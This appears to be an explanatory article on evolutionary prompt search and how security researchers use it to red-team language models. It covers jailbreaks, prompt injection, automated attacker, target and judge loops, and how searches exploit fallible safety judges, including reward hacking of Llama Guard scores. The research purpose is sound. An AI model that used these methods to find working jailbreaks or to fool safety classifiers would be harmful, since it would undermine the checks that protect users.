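# Evolutionary search over language-model prompts: diversity archives, island populations and their use in security research

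## What evolutionary prompt search is and why security researchers use it

Evolutionary prompt search is an automated method for finding texts that make a language model respond in a particular way. A language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, takes in a text called a prompt and produces a text in reply. The search keeps a collection of prompts, has a language model rewrite some of them, scores the results and keeps the better ones, often repeating this for thousands of rounds. It descends from genetic algorithms, a family of search methods loosely modeled on natural selection.

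Developers can use the method to improve a prompt for everyday work. Security researchers use it to find prompts that make a model fail, so that someone can fix the model before an attacker finds the same prompts.

### The basic loop

A harmless version of the task is to look for trivia questions that a given model answers wrongly. Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, ran such a search against Llama 2-chat 7B, a small chat model from Meta. Reduced to essentials, a search of this kind goes as follows:

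1. A language model writes a few dozen starting questions, the population. One of them might be "What is the capital of Australia?"
2. The program picks a question and passes it to the mutator, the language model that does the rewriting. Back comes, say, "Which city housed Australia's parliament before it moved to Canberra in 1927?"
3. The program puts the new question to the target, the model under test, and grades the answer. The grade is the question's fitness: high if the target gets it wrong, low if it gets it right.
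4. If the new question scores better than a question already in the population, it takes that question's place. The program then returns to step 2.

Step 2 is variation and step 4 is selection. A model that can name the capital of Australia might still hastily answer "Canberra" to the second question. If it does, the search keeps that question and starts later rewrites from it. Mitchell and Forrest (1993), in *Genetic Algorithms and Artificial Life*, describe the simple genetic algorithm in nearly the same steps, except that it replaces the whole population each generation.

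Any model would fail a question with no correct answer, so that failure would not reveal a weakness specific to the model being tested. Samvelyan and colleagues therefore also put each question to a larger model, Llama 2-chat 70B, and had a judge compare the two answers.

The loop has no natural end, so researchers fix an evaluation budget, the number of candidates the search may score before it stops. In *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models*, Shelar and Desell (2026) started each run from 50 prompts and stopped after 2,000 evaluations. Every evaluation requires at least one reply from the target and one verdict on that reply, so researchers usually compare searches by evaluation budget rather than by computing time.

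Samvelyan and colleagues tested whether the inheritance in step 2 helps by comparing their search on the trivia task with a version that wrote every new question from scratch. They sorted the questions into a grid by topic, question word and length. Rewriting old questions gave a mean fitness of 0.91, against 0.79 from scratch, and filled 97% of the grid instead of 90%. The rewritten questions also overlapped less in wording. The from-scratch version left gaps mainly among the short questions. Inheritance therefore helps, though a fair part of the result comes from having a competent language model write many questions.

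### Why prompts suit this kind of search

Researchers who hold a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can compute a gradient, which shows how to change the input slightly to push the output in the desired direction. A tester who reaches the model through a website sees only the text that comes back, and so cannot compute one. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) describes such "black box" problems in general terms. The searcher can measure how well a solution performs but cannot inspect the function that determines its performance. This rules out methods that follow a gradient, but not evolutionary search, which needs only the scores.

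The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), uses the term query access for the ability to send inputs to a model and read its outputs. Every ordinary user has at least this much access. Testers with only query access also have alternatives to evolution. NIST notes that some prompts found by gradient methods on a model with public weights also work on closed models, and that a tester with a good automatic judge can train a separate model to write attacks. The advantage of evolution is that it requires neither access to model weights nor a training run for the attacking model.

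The other half of the case is that classical genetic algorithms change candidates at random, which ruins most structured text. Holland writes in *Genetic Algorithms* that mutating the text of a FORTRAN program usually produces "no program at all". Randomly changing letters in a trivia question would mostly produce gibberish too.

*Evolution through Large Models* (Lehman, Jain and colleagues, 2022) compared random mutation of code with mutation by a language model. The researchers planted up to five bugs in a short function that adds four bits and returns the remainder after division by two: four misnamed variables, and a division by three instead of two. A mutation succeeded only if it fixed every bug in a single step. With random mutation, the success rate fell exponentially as bugs were added, and none of 100,000 attempts fixed all five. A language model with 300 million parameters, small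 by later standards, could fix all five. It had learned from records of edits by human programmers, so it tended to make related changes together.

That experiment involved code for a function with a known correct form. Lehman and colleagues mention natural language only as a possible extension, but the reason for the success applies well there too. A model that has read a great deal of prose can move a question from geography to chemistry, or double its length, and return a grammatical question each time, so almost every candidate evaluated is worth scoring.

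### Premature convergence and the trouble with a single winner

Suppose the target happens to give a wrong answer to an early question about the date of a medieval treaty. It also gets rewrites of that question wrong, since they concern the same treaty, so they outscore the half-formed questions about chemistry or sport. After some rounds, the whole population consists of treaty questions. This is premature convergence, the loss of variety in a population before the search has found good solutions. Rewriting a treaty question mostly produces another treaty question, and selection has already removed any mediocre chemistry question that could have led to a much harder one.

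Evolutionary searches have been at risk of losing variety since the field began. In Holland's algorithm, mutation flips roughly one symbol in 10,000, and he regards it mainly as insurance against the population becoming uniform and unable to evolve further. Later researchers tried stronger remedies, such as raising the mutation rate when progress stalled, rewarding candidates for being unusual, or splitting the population into islands that evolve separately and occasionally exchange members. Mouret and Clune found that these remedies helped, but that searches still tended to settle early on one or a few good solutions. Prompt searches show the same tendency. Shelar and Desell tested several ways of grouping similar prompts into species to protect variety, and in every configuration the top-scoring prompts still grew more alike in meaning as the search went on.

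Searching for a single best prompt creates another problem for testers, even if the search never converges too soon. If it found the hardest trivia question of all, the developers could correct the model on that question and still not know that it also fails on unit conversions and on questions phrased in the negative. Defenders need to know about every kind of prompt that works, whereas an attacker needs only one, and a ranking with a single winner does not give defenders that information.

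One main reason Samvelyan and colleagues give for deliberately seeking variety is that a narrow set of prompts is poor material for both diagnosing a model's weaknesses and training it to do better. Their other reason is that a prompt that succeeds in one category may need only a small change to succeed in another, so weak or odd candidates can serve as stepping stones. Testing unpromising categories leaves fewer evaluations for improving the best prompt, but for a tester this tradeoff is usually worthwhile.

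Quality-diversity search methods look for many solutions that are each good and that differ from one another in chosen ways.

### The vocabulary of security testing

Red teaming means testing a system by deliberately trying to make it fail. Much of it is still done by hand, which "tends to probe only a thin slice" of the possible prompts, according to *Diversifying Toxicity Search in Large Language Models Through Speciation* (2026). Researchers automate red teaming to try to cover a wider range.

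Two kinds of failure, jailbreaks and prompt injections, recur in this research. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, whose prompt gets a model to produce what it was trained to refuse. In a prompt injection, the attacker is a third party who plants hostile instructions in data that the model reads while working for someone else, such as a web page it is summarising. The user is often the victim. NIST traces this weakness to language models receiving instructions and data through the same channel. (NIST calls this case indirect prompt injection. Its broader term, prompt injection, also covers users who override an application developer's instructions.) A search program can rewrite the user's whole message when looking for jailbreaks, but only the planted text when looking for injections.

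Automated red teaming has the same roles as the trivia game. NIST describes an attacker model, a target model and a judge, with no need for a person to refine each attempt. In an evolutionary search, the mutator is the attacker. The judge scores or compares the target's responses, and it may be a language model, a classifier trained to recognise harmful text, or an ordinary program. Papers use different names for these roles. Shelar and Desell, for example, call the mutator a prompt generator, the target a response generator and the judge a moderation oracle.

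Most results in this literature are reported as an attack success rate, the share of test prompts that produce the unwanted behaviour according to a specified judge. This rate is easy to misread in two ways.

Readers can misread an attack success rate if they overlook which prompts it counts or how success was judged. Samvelyan and colleagues report a rate of about 92% against Llama 2-chat 7B. This is the share of successes among the 100 prompts left in the collection after 2,000 rounds of selection, not the chance that any single attempt succeeds. In a cybersecurity test by the same researchers, an automatic evaluation counted every final prompt against Llama 2-chat 70B as a success, while human experts accepted 80% of them. A success rate also doesn't measure variety, since a hundred paraphrases of one working prompt would score 100%.

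### From bit strings to prompts

According to Mitchell and Forrest, several computer scientists independently experimented with artificial evolution in the 1950s and 1960s. John Holland developed the genetic algorithm at the University of Michigan and set out its theory in a 1975 book. He represented candidate solutions as strings of ones and zeros. His algorithm produced new strings mainly by crossover, in which two parent strings exchange segments, because earlier attempts that relied on mutation had worked poorly.

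For decades, researchers almost always used evolutionary search to find one best solution, selecting candidates by fitness. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) showed how badly this can mislead the search. Lehman and Stanley evolved controllers for a simulated robot in mazes with dead ends close to the goal. When fitness meant closeness to the goal, robots collected in the dead ends, and only 3 of 40 runs solved the harder maze. Selecting parents at random solved it in 4. They then ignored the goal and rewarded a robot for finishing where no earlier robot had finished. This method, called novelty search, solved the maze in 39 of 40 runs.

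In the same study, Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls from the maze, so that a robot could wander off into empty space and be "novel" there indefinitely. Novelty search then solved the maze in 5 of 100 runs, and fitness-based search in 2. Language is similarly open-ended. A search can keep producing new trivia questions forever without finding one that the target gets wrong, so novelty alone is unlikely to be enough.

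MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune described in 2015, combines the two aims. The user chooses some features, and the algorithm keeps the best candidate it has found for each combination of their values. In Mouret and Clune's examples, this also tended to find a better overall candidate than searching directly for the best one, although they presented the data as preliminary.

Language models entered evolutionary search in 2022, when Lehman and colleagues used one as the mutation operator in MAP-Elites. Starting from one mediocre human design, their system produced hundreds of thousands of working programs, each describing a walking robot in a two-dimensional world. Mutation, a minor safeguard in Holland's scheme, had become the main source of new candidates. Other researchers applied the technique to prompts, first to improve performance on ordinary tasks and later, as *Distributed Quality-Diversity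 Search for Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) describes, to provoke harmful output.

The early evolutionary attacks on language models mostly refined one solution at a time. In 2024, Rainbow Teaming, from researchers at Meta, University College London and Oxford, became the first work to apply quality-diversity search to adversarial prompts. It was built around a MAP-Elites grid. The most similar earlier system, QDAIF (2023), used such a grid to collect varied creative writing, so it stored a model's outputs rather than the prompts that produced them.

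Several successors keep the grid but change what goes into it or how the search fills it. Others, including Shelar and Desell's, drop fixed categories and let groups form during the search. The targets have also changed. *T-MAP* (2026) applies MAP-Elites to agents, which are language models that operate software tools, and its judge examines the whole sequence of actions that a prompt sets off.

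## How a language model mutates and combines prompts

In the trivia search, the program gave the mutator a question and got a new one back. The search's designer has to decide which question to send, what to include with it, what to ask for, and which replies to discard without scoring.

Most of the published detail on these decisions comes from searches that improve a prompt for ordinary tasks. In these searches, the prompt is an instruction, such as "Solve the problem and give the answer as a number", that the program places before every question in a test set. Fitness is the share of questions the target answers correctly. A search for failures rewards different results but can use the same mutation step.

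### One generation, step by step

A generation begins with the choice of parents. *EvoPrompt* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2023), an early system of this kind, used roulette-wheel selection, in which a prompt with score s_i becomes a parent with probability s_i / Σ s_j, its share of the population's total score. If three prompts score 0.8, 0.6 and 0.6, the program picks the first 40% of the time and each of the others 30%. *Promptbreeder* (Fernando, Banarse and colleagues, 2023) used tournaments instead. It drew two members of the population and replaced the less fit one with a mutated copy of the other.

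The exact selection formula seems to matter less than not always choosing the best prompt. When Guo and colleagues replaced the roulette wheel with purely random choice, accuracy at rating the sentiment of sentences fell only from 49.9% to 48.7%. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) tested the opposite extreme, always rewriting the current best prompt. This gained an average of 6.1 points over four tasks, while the paper's own selection rule gained 12.4. The search that always rewrote the best prompt found one early improvement, then used up its budget trying to refine it without success.

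For each question in a validation set, GEPA records which prompts score best. It drops any prompt if another scores at least as well on every question and better on at least one. The remaining prompts form a Pareto front, from which GEPA draws a parent with probability proportional to the number of questions on which that prompt has the best score. A prompt with a mediocre average can therefore still be chosen as a parent if it is the only one that solves some hard question.

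Next the program assembles the mutator's input. Fernando and colleagues write the simplest case as P′ = LLM(M + P), where P is the parent, M is an instruction such as "Make a variant of the prompt", and the plus sign joins the two texts. Some of their other operators gave the mutator a numbered list of the population's prompts and asked it to continue the list. In early trials that included fitness values, the model mostly copied existing entries. When they sorted the list from worst to best, the new prompts were too similar to the last entry. They eventually told the model, falsely, that the list ran from best to worst, which made the output more varied. These observations date from 2023, and GEPA does give its mutator scores, along with much other information.

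The program then checks the model's reply. If the reply is code or a structured plan, the program can test its validity directly. *Evolving Deeper LLM Thinking* (Lee, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) evolved travel and meeting plans instead of prompts, and allowed the model five attempts at each plan before giving up. Almost any English reply is a valid prompt, so prompt searches often run a short trial instead. In the search studied in *What Should the Reflector See?* (Zhou and Cheng, 2026), most versions first tried each rewrite on three questions. The program ran a full evaluation, on roughly 100 to 150 questions, only if the rewrite beat its parent in the trial. With so few questions, luck will decide many of these trials, but most rewrites are not worth a full evaluation.

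The last step is to remove near-copies, which take as much computation to score as original prompts and add nothing to the population. Lee and colleagues delete exact duplicates. Fernando and colleagues convert each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and leave a prompt off the mutator's list if its similarity to another entry exceeds 0.95 on a scale where identical texts score 1. Samvelyan and colleagues discard rewrites that share too much wording with their parent.

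### Rewriting a single prompt

The least constrained operator asks the model for a variant of a prompt without specifying how to change it. The wording of that request affects the variants, so Fernando and colleagues let the search evolve the wording too. Each member of their population had its own mutation instruction, M, along with its prompts. From time to time, the program asked the model to "summarize and improve" M, then applied the new M to the prompt. Instructions that produced good prompts stayed in the population with those prompts.

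This was one of nine operators that Promptbreeder chose among at random. Another prompted the model for new hints about the problem without using the existing population. A third gave the model a worked solution that had led to a correct answer and had it infer an instruction that could have produced that solution. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the search reached 83.9% with Google's PaLM 2-L. The best prompt from another optimizer, "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step", had reached 80.2%. Promptbreeder's best prompt was essentially the single word "SOLUTION", which a person would be unlikely to try. Removing any of the self-modifying operators lowered results in nearly all tests.

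A program can also request a particular feature. In the trivia search, it can give the mutator a geography question and request a chemistry question, or the same question at twice the length. Samvelyan and colleagues' search works this way. The mutator still writes the new prompt, but the program chooses what kind of change to make, so the spread of topics no longer depends on which ones the mutator tends to choose. The mutator may still return another geography question, so the program should check the output.

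### Combining two parents

*EvoMaestro* (Liang, Cheng et al., 2026) describes how mutation and crossover usually work in program search. In mutation the model reads one parent and proposes an edit, and in crossover it reads two or more and combines their ideas. Prompt search uses both operations in the same way. Holland's crossover exchanged segments of two bit strings, whereas a language model can match parts by meaning. Suppose one parent is "Classify this review as positive or negative" and the other is "Read the text carefully, then say whether the writer liked the film". A sensible child would be "Read this review carefully, then classify it as positive or negative". Cutting both prompts in the middle and swapping the halves would rarely produce one as usable.

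In the first version of EvoPrompt, GPT-3.5 crossed two parent prompts this way and then mutated the child. Each round produced as many new prompts as the population held, and the program kept the best half of the old and new prompts combined.

The second version borrows from differential evolution, a method for optimizing lists of numbers. That method builds a new candidate as y = a + F(b − c): it takes the difference between two members b and c, scales it by a factor F, and adds it to a third member a. It then mixes y with an existing candidate x, and keeps the result if it beats x. Guo and colleagues translated each piece into an instruction for the language model:

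1. Find the parts in which two randomly chosen prompts differ.
2. Mutate only those parts.
3. Work the mutated parts into the best prompt found so far.
4. Cross the result with the prompt that is up for replacement.

Surviving prompts have all done reasonably well, so whatever two of them share is probably useful and should be kept. On a task of separating subjective from objective sentences, mutating only the differences between prompts gave 75.6% accuracy, while mutating everything gave 69.9%. On a text simplification task, the advantage was only half a point. Averaged over seven classification tasks with Alpaca 7B, a small open model, the version that mutates only the differences reached 77.1% and the simpler crossover version reached 76.3%. An earlier method that relied mainly on sampling many prompts and keeping the best reached 73.8%.

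Crossover has not reliably improved results since then. GEPA includes an optional merge for systems that contain several prompts, such as one for writing a search query and another for composing the answer. It takes the better version of each prompt from two separate lines of descent, without blending their wording. With GPT-4.1 Mini, merging raised the average score over six tasks from 65.2 to 66.4. With Qwen3 8B, a small open model from Alibaba, it lowered the average from 54.9 to 52.4, and on one instruction-following task the score fell below that of the unoptimized prompt. Agrawal and colleagues attribute this to timing, because merging helps when the two lines have developed different strategies, and they used the same schedule for both models.

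### Rewriting from an analysis of failures

Unlike the operators described so far, GEPA gives the mutator information about why a prompt scored badly, and several optimizers from 2026 build on it. GEPA runs the parent prompt on a small batch of training questions and records everything the system wrote, including its reasoning and any use of tools. The grader returns a score and, where it can, a written explanation, such as a compiler's error message or a list of the requirements that an answer missed. Given the parent prompt and all of this, the mutator has to work out which parts of the prompt led to successes or failures, then write a new version. If the new prompt does better on the same batch, GEPA adds it to the pool and scores it on the full validation set.

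One of the test systems answers questions that need facts from two documents. After finding the first document, a language model has to write a search query for the second. The starting prompt only named the inputs and the output. The evolved prompt added an explanation that the first document usually covers only one of the things mentioned in the question, and an instruction to target the missing one without paraphrasing the question. It also included an example in which the first document gives the population of a small parish, the question concerns the wider region, and the next query should therefore search for the region. With Qwen3 8B, accuracy on this task rose from 42.3% to 62.3%.

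With GEPA, the average score across all six tasks rose from 45.2 to 54.9 for Qwen3 8B and from 53.0 to 65.2 for GPT-4.1 Mini. Agrawal and colleagues also trained Qwen3 8B with reinforcement learning, which changes the model's weights, and reached an average of 48.9. Reinforcement learning used 24,000 trial runs per task, while GEPA used about 3,900 on average. Reinforcement learning scored higher than GEPA on one task, a set of competition mathematics problems, by 38 to 32.

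Lee and colleagues found a similar advantage for written feedback outside prompt optimization. In their search, the model first acts as a critic, analysing a draft plan and the errors listed by a checking program, and then as an author, writing a better plan. With a limit of 800 candidate plans per problem, the search solved 95.6% of the problems in a travel-planning benchmark. Drawing up to 800 independent plans from the same model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, solved 55.6%. The gap between rewriting and starting afresh is much wider than in the trivia experiment of Samvelyan and colleagues, probably because a flawed itinerary comes with a list of specific faults to repair.

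The benefit of showing failures to the mutator depends heavily on the task. Zhou and Cheng kept a GEPA-like search fixed and varied the evidence the mutator saw, using Qwen3.5-9B as both target and mutator on five sets of questions. The table gives the average change in test accuracy for four of their nine strategies.

| Evidence given to the mutator | Mean gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Failures only | 8.0 |
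| A balanced mix of failures and successes | 7.5 |
| No examples, but the program tests five rewrites on a few questions and keeps the best | 4.5 |
| No examples and no such test | 1.4 |

Trying several blind rewrites, without showing the mutator any examples, produced more than half of the best strategy's gain. The failures-only strategy's average gain came largely from one set of mathematics problems, where accuracy rose from 34.0% to 67.7%. Its mean gain over the other four sets was about 1.5 points, including a loss of 3.1 points on graduate-level science questions. No strategy did best on all five sets. Zhou and Cheng ran each search once, with one small model, so modest differences between strategies may be noise.

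The evolved prompts show what such a mutator learns. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) describes a GEPA run that raised a DeepSeek model's score on a mathematics benchmark from 85.2% to 90.8%, while a hand-written prompt raised it by only 2 points. The evolved prompt instructed the model to output only the final answer and to give exact values instead of decimals. The grader then accepted answers it had previously rejected for their format. The improvement is real for anyone who needs answers in that format, but it doesn't necessarily mean that the model reasoned better.

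Failure analysis can also fill a prompt with special cases. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) applied GEPA to the prompt of an agent that works on a computer's command line. The prompt grew from 5 lines to 103 after a first phase of optimization and to 195 after a second, mostly through named lessons about individual tasks. Some of the text appeared to hardcode details of the first tasks, and the lessons from those tasks transferred badly to others. By contrast, Agrawal and colleagues obtained prompts up to nine times shorter than those of a competing optimizer that fills its prompts with worked examples.

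Researchers now apply the same operator to more than prompts. In *Beneath the Surface* (2026), GEPA could revise an entire agent. On one benchmark, the version it selected included changes to the code that runs the agent's shell commands.

### The mutator's own bias

When a population narrows during a search, either selection or the mutator could be the cause. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) removed selection, so any convergence had to come from the mutation process. They gave a language model a small computer program and asked for a mutated version, then asked for a mutation of whatever valid program came back, and so on for 300 steps.

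The programs steer an agent around a grid and are written in a language with fewer than twenty building blocks. Gurkan and colleagues counted the distinct programs and distinct skeletons in each chain. A skeleton keeps a program's control structure and blanks out the details. For example, "if there is a wall ahead, turn left, otherwise move forward" and "if there is a hazard to the right, turn right, otherwise do nothing" are different programs with the same skeleton.

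The first experiment tested 50 wordings of the mutation instruction on three starting programs each, using Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a small Google model. In 87% of these 150 chains, the model produced fewer than 20 skeletons in 300 steps. More than 93% of the mutations in those chains therefore returned to a structure that had already occurred. The median chain had about 10 skeletons. For comparison, another 150 chains used a classical operator, which replaces a randomly chosen part of the program with a randomly generated one. Those chains averaged about 270 distinct programs and 143 skeletons, so the programming language allowed plenty of variety.

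The wording of the instruction made a large difference. Gurkan and colleagues picked four wordings that spanned the range of results and ran each one 30 times from the same starting program. The table shows the averages, with the classical operator from the first experiment for comparison.

| Instruction to the mutator | Distinct programs | Distinct skeletons |
|---|---|---|
| "Generate a program that includes exploratory modifications." | 269 | 140 |
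| "Create a program with minor but meaningful modifications." | 52 | 6 |
| "Produce a program that has been slightly restructured." | 44 | 16 |
| "Generate a program with a small mutation applied." | 52 | 1.7 |
| Classical random operator | about 270 | about 143 |

A good instruction can thus produce as much variety as random mutation. Such instructions are hard to find, since only a few of the 50 did so well and their wording was a poor guide to how they would perform. For example, two instructions explicitly asked for structural change, but starting from the smallest program, one led to 28 distinct programs and the other to 124.

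Many chains ended in short loops. In one typical case, the model produced a series of different programs and then alternated between the same two for most of the 300 steps.

A final experiment compared five models, two of which were also tested with reasoning, where the model works through the problem in writing before answering. Reasoning increased variety in both. Claude Sonnet 4 produced as few as 6 programs, all with the same skeleton, while GPT-5 Mini with reasoning produced up to 301 programs and 225 skeletons, more variety than the classical operator. Each combination of model and instruction ran only once, so the ranking of models is tentative. Most of the models were also small, and a search that uses a large reasoning model may show less of this bias.

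The larger limit is that Gurkan and colleagues studied small programs, not prompts. English offers far more ways to vary a sentence than their programming language offers to vary a program. Repeating a structure may also matter less in a prompt, because questions with much the same form, such as "What is the capital of Australia?" and "What is the chemical symbol for tungsten?", can test quite different knowledge.

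There is similar evidence for ordinary text, however. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had models paraphrase a sentence, then paraphrase the paraphrase, for 15 rounds. The wording began to alternate between two forms, with each version resembling the one from two rounds before, although the researchers had expected it to keep drifting. For example, a trivia question might alternate between "Which city is the capital of Australia?" and "What is Australia's capital city?" In dynamical systems theory, a set of states that a process settles into is called an attractor.

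Wang and colleagues measured the effect with τ = 1 − (average of d(T_i, T_{i−2})), where T_i is the text after round i and d is the share of the text that has to change to turn one version into the other. A perfect two-step cycle gives τ = 1. On English sentences, GPT-4o mini scored 0.83 and Llama 3 70B, one of the less repetitive models, scored 0.60. A direct paraphrase typically differs from its source by d = 0.68, a similarity of only 0.32.

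Most attempts to break the cycle failed or only weakened it. It persisted when the program switched at random among four instructions and when it rotated among four models. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's word choices more random, made the texts vary more but did not end the cycle until they became nonsense. Replacing 5% of the words with synonyms between rounds hardly helped, while swapping words around helped more. When the model also received the version before the current one and had to write something different from both, the texts settled into a cycle of three.

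This setup favoured repetition in two ways. A paraphrase must keep the original meaning, whereas most mutation instructions allow it to change. The program also carried forward the most probable of ten paraphrases in each round. Picking one of the ten at random instead weakened the cycle with little loss of meaning. The results therefore apply most directly to free rewriting and least to requests for a new topic.

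### Why variety has to come from outside the mutator

The simplest mutator takes one parent prompt and has no record of its earlier outputs. If the model tends to produce certain forms, each call pulls the population towards them, and the repetition is visible only when calls are compared. Better instructions help, but their effect is hard to predict. The three-step cycle suggests that giving the mutator a short memory may only make the cycle longer.

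Selection might counteract the mutator's bias by removing favoured forms that score badly, but Gurkan and colleagues leave that question open. Selection could equally strengthen the bias if the favoured forms also score well. In Shelar and Desell's prompt searches, the best prompts grew more alike even with both selection and a mechanism to protect variety.

The results with reasoning suggest that stronger models may well lose much of this bias. But even an unbiased model that is given one geography question has no information about the rest of the population, which may already hold forty geography questions and none on chemistry. Only the surrounding program has that information. It can use it to choose parents, as GEPA does by keeping any prompt that scores best on at least one question, or to choose which feature to request. The program can also introduce new material. Lee and colleagues,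 for example, start about one rewriting session in six without a parent.

Deleting exact duplicates is not enough, because candidates with different text can share the same skeleton. The chains that used "a small mutation applied" contained 52 distinct programs on average, but in most of those chains every program had the same skeleton. Detecting this repetition requires comparing candidates by their features or their meaning.

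## How candidates are scored, and how scoring errors mislead the search

After the mutator writes a new prompt and the target replies, the program must decide whether the prompt is better than those it already holds. If the prompt is an arithmetic question, the program can compare the reply with the right answer. Deciding whether a reply is unsafe takes judgement, and most searches use another model, the judge, for this. The judge makes mistakes, and the search tends to accumulate prompts that it wrongly scored as successful, because the program cannot distinguish them from prompts that work.

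### Three ways to score a reply

A classifier is a model trained to sort texts into categories, and it can report a probability for each category. *RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025) defines fitness as the probability that Llama Guard 3, Meta's safety classifier, gives to the label "unsafe", and its search keeps every prompt that scores above 0.6. Searches that sort prompts into species also rank them by a moderation score. Each prompt is scored independently, so the computation grows only in proportion to the number of candidates.

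A pairwise judge compares two replies. Samvelyan and colleagues gave Llama 2 70B the replies to a new prompt and to the prompt already stored for the same category, without the prompts themselves, and asked which reply was more harmful. They kept the prompt that produced the more harmful reply. This method needs no numerical scale, but it requires many model calls: each round took four to the judge, two to the mutator and one to the target. Dang and colleagues store many prompts per category, and comparing each new prompt with all of them would take even more calls.

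An ordinary program can score a candidate when success leaves a trace that the program can inspect. For example, it can check whether an agent added an event to a calendar by looking for the event. The result is hard to dispute, but a yes or no can't guide the search toward the failed attempts that came closest.

Programs that inspect words instead of actions are much less reliable. Keyword matching, a common rule, counts a reply as a success if it contains none of the phrases on a list of typical refusals. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) applied this rule to attacks that translate a request into a less common language. It gave a success rate of 96.0%, while a Qwen3 model that graded how specific and convincing the replies were gave 2.7%. In a sample of 50 replies from one target, 31 only translated the request back into English, which avoids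 every refusal phrase but doesn't answer the request.

### Why a fixed scale saturates

A score that is a probability cannot exceed 1. Once a stored prompt scores close to 1, almost nothing can replace it, and the scores no longer distinguish adequate prompts from excellent ones.

Samvelyan and colleagues tested this by running their search against Llama 2-chat 7B, once with the pairwise judge and once with Llama Guard's probability as the score. The probability version soon reached the maximum score and then made few changes to its archive, the stored collection of prompts, while the pairwise version kept replacing prompts. The probability version ended with the higher success rate according to Llama Guard but the lower one according to GPT-4, which was not used in the search. It had partly optimized for Llama Guard's score instead of finding unsafe replies, a failure known as reward hacking.

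The continuing replacements are weaker evidence than the GPT-4 result. According to *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026), pairwise judges can change their verdicts from run to run, and their preferences can be circular, with A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A. A search could cycle through three such prompts indefinitely without improving.

The reward hacking result also matters for interpreting later work. Dang and colleagues report that, from one set of starting prompts, the top-scoring prompts in their archive succeeded 89% of the time against Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, compared with 3% for Rainbow Teaming. Their search used the smallest Llama Guard 3 model as its judge, and they measured the final success rates with a larger one. Some of the gap may therefore come from optimizing for what Llama Guard flags. Scoring both archives with an unrelated judge would show how much.

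### Order bias and majority votes

Pairwise judges often favour a reply because of its position. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) had three small models judge 1,120 pairs of answers in both orders. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave inconsistent verdicts on 25.3% of the pairs, Qwen3 4B on 44.4% and Llama 3 8B on 76.2%. Newer models still differ widely. *BayesJudge* (2026) tested judges on text summaries and found that Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict depended on the order for 908 pairs. It chose whichever summary came second in 794 of these and whichever came first in only one. DeepSeek V4 Flash had 142 order-dependent pairs and leaned much less towards the second position.

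If a judge favors whichever reply comes second, a search that always lists the new prompt's reply second would keep replacing good prompts with worse ones. The usual remedy is to repeat the comparison with the positions swapped. A judge that always picks the second reply then picks each reply once, and the bias cancels out. The program still needs a rule for ties. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) picks a winner at random when the two orders disagree. A search could instead keep the stored prompt, so that only a consistent win changes the archive.

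Majority votes reduce the effect of random variation in a judge's decisions. Suppose a judge picks the right reply 70% of the time, independently on each try. A majority of three votes is then right 78% of the time, and a majority of five 84%. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) says extra trials help "quickly at first, then with diminishing returns". Voting cannot correct a judge that is usually wrong about some kind of reply. If the judge is right 40% of the time, a majority of five is right 32% of the time.

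Samvelyan and colleagues combined the two remedies by asking twice in each order and taking the majority.

### How well judges agree with people

Samvelyan and colleagues drew 100 prompts and replies from their archives to check the evaluators that produced their success rates. Four of the researchers labelled each reply as safe or unsafe, without knowing the mix of targets or the automatic success rates. On these replies, the success rate was 66% according to GPT-4, 70% according to the humans and 77% according to Llama Guard. Raters who assigned labels at random at those rates would agree more than half the time, so the table includes this chance agreement rate for comparison.

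| Raters | Agreement | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Human and human | 83% | 58% |
| Human and GPT-4 | 81% | 56% |
| Human and Llama Guard | 78% | 61% |

GPT-4 agreed with human raters about as well as the raters agreed with one another, and Llama Guard did somewhat worse after correcting for chance agreement. The comparison used only 100 replies, so a gap of a few points could be luck.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a much larger audit, was less favourable. It compared four other safety judges with 6,642 human labels on replies from four open models under several kinds of attack. The judges did only slightly better than guessing on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies. Changing the threshold at which a judge calls a reply harmful did not solve the problem.

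These accuracies do not apply to replies in general, because people labelled only replies that another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful. The sample therefore contained few plain refusals, which are easy to judge. By the paper's counts, people found 5,205 of the flagged replies harmless, although the percentages printed beside the counts are swapped. This selection does make the audit more relevant to evolutionary search, because an archive also consists of prompts that some judge has already passed. The audit included attacks that try up to 10,000 random variations of a prompt and can produce garbled replies, which may explain part of the contrast with the earlier check.

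A search that selects prompts with a fallible judge can keep prompts that the judge wrongly passed, as happened in a cybersecurity test by Samvelyan and colleagues. Their search looked for prompts that led a model to write insecure code or assist with a cyberattack, and sorted them into 100 combinations of attack tactic and prompt length. The automatic judge passed every final prompt against all four target models. Human experts, who checked one run, accepted 94% of the prompts for Llama 2-chat 7B, 92% for CodeLlama 7B, and 80% for both Llama 2-chat 70B and CodeLlama 34B.

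The two targets with the lowest human scores also made up the judge. Llama 2-chat 70B analysed each reply, and CodeLlama 34B gave the final verdict. The judge may have been worse at assessing replies from its own models, or larger models may produce near-misses that are harder to recognize. Four targets are too few to tell which explanation is right.

### How a search collects false successes

Suppose a judge wrongly passes 5% of failures, and a search tries 20 prompts for one cell of its grid, such as short questions about chemistry, and none of them works. The chance that the judge correctly rejects all 20 is 0.95^20, or 36%, which leaves a 64% chance of at least one false success. In a grid of 100 cells with 20 such attempts each, about 64 cells would end up with a false success, so the reported success rate would be about 64% even though no prompt worked.

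A false success in an ordinary test only adds one to a count, but in a search it can also become a parent, and its offspring may inherit the feature that caused the scoring error. If the false success already scores near the maximum, a genuine success may be unable to displace it.

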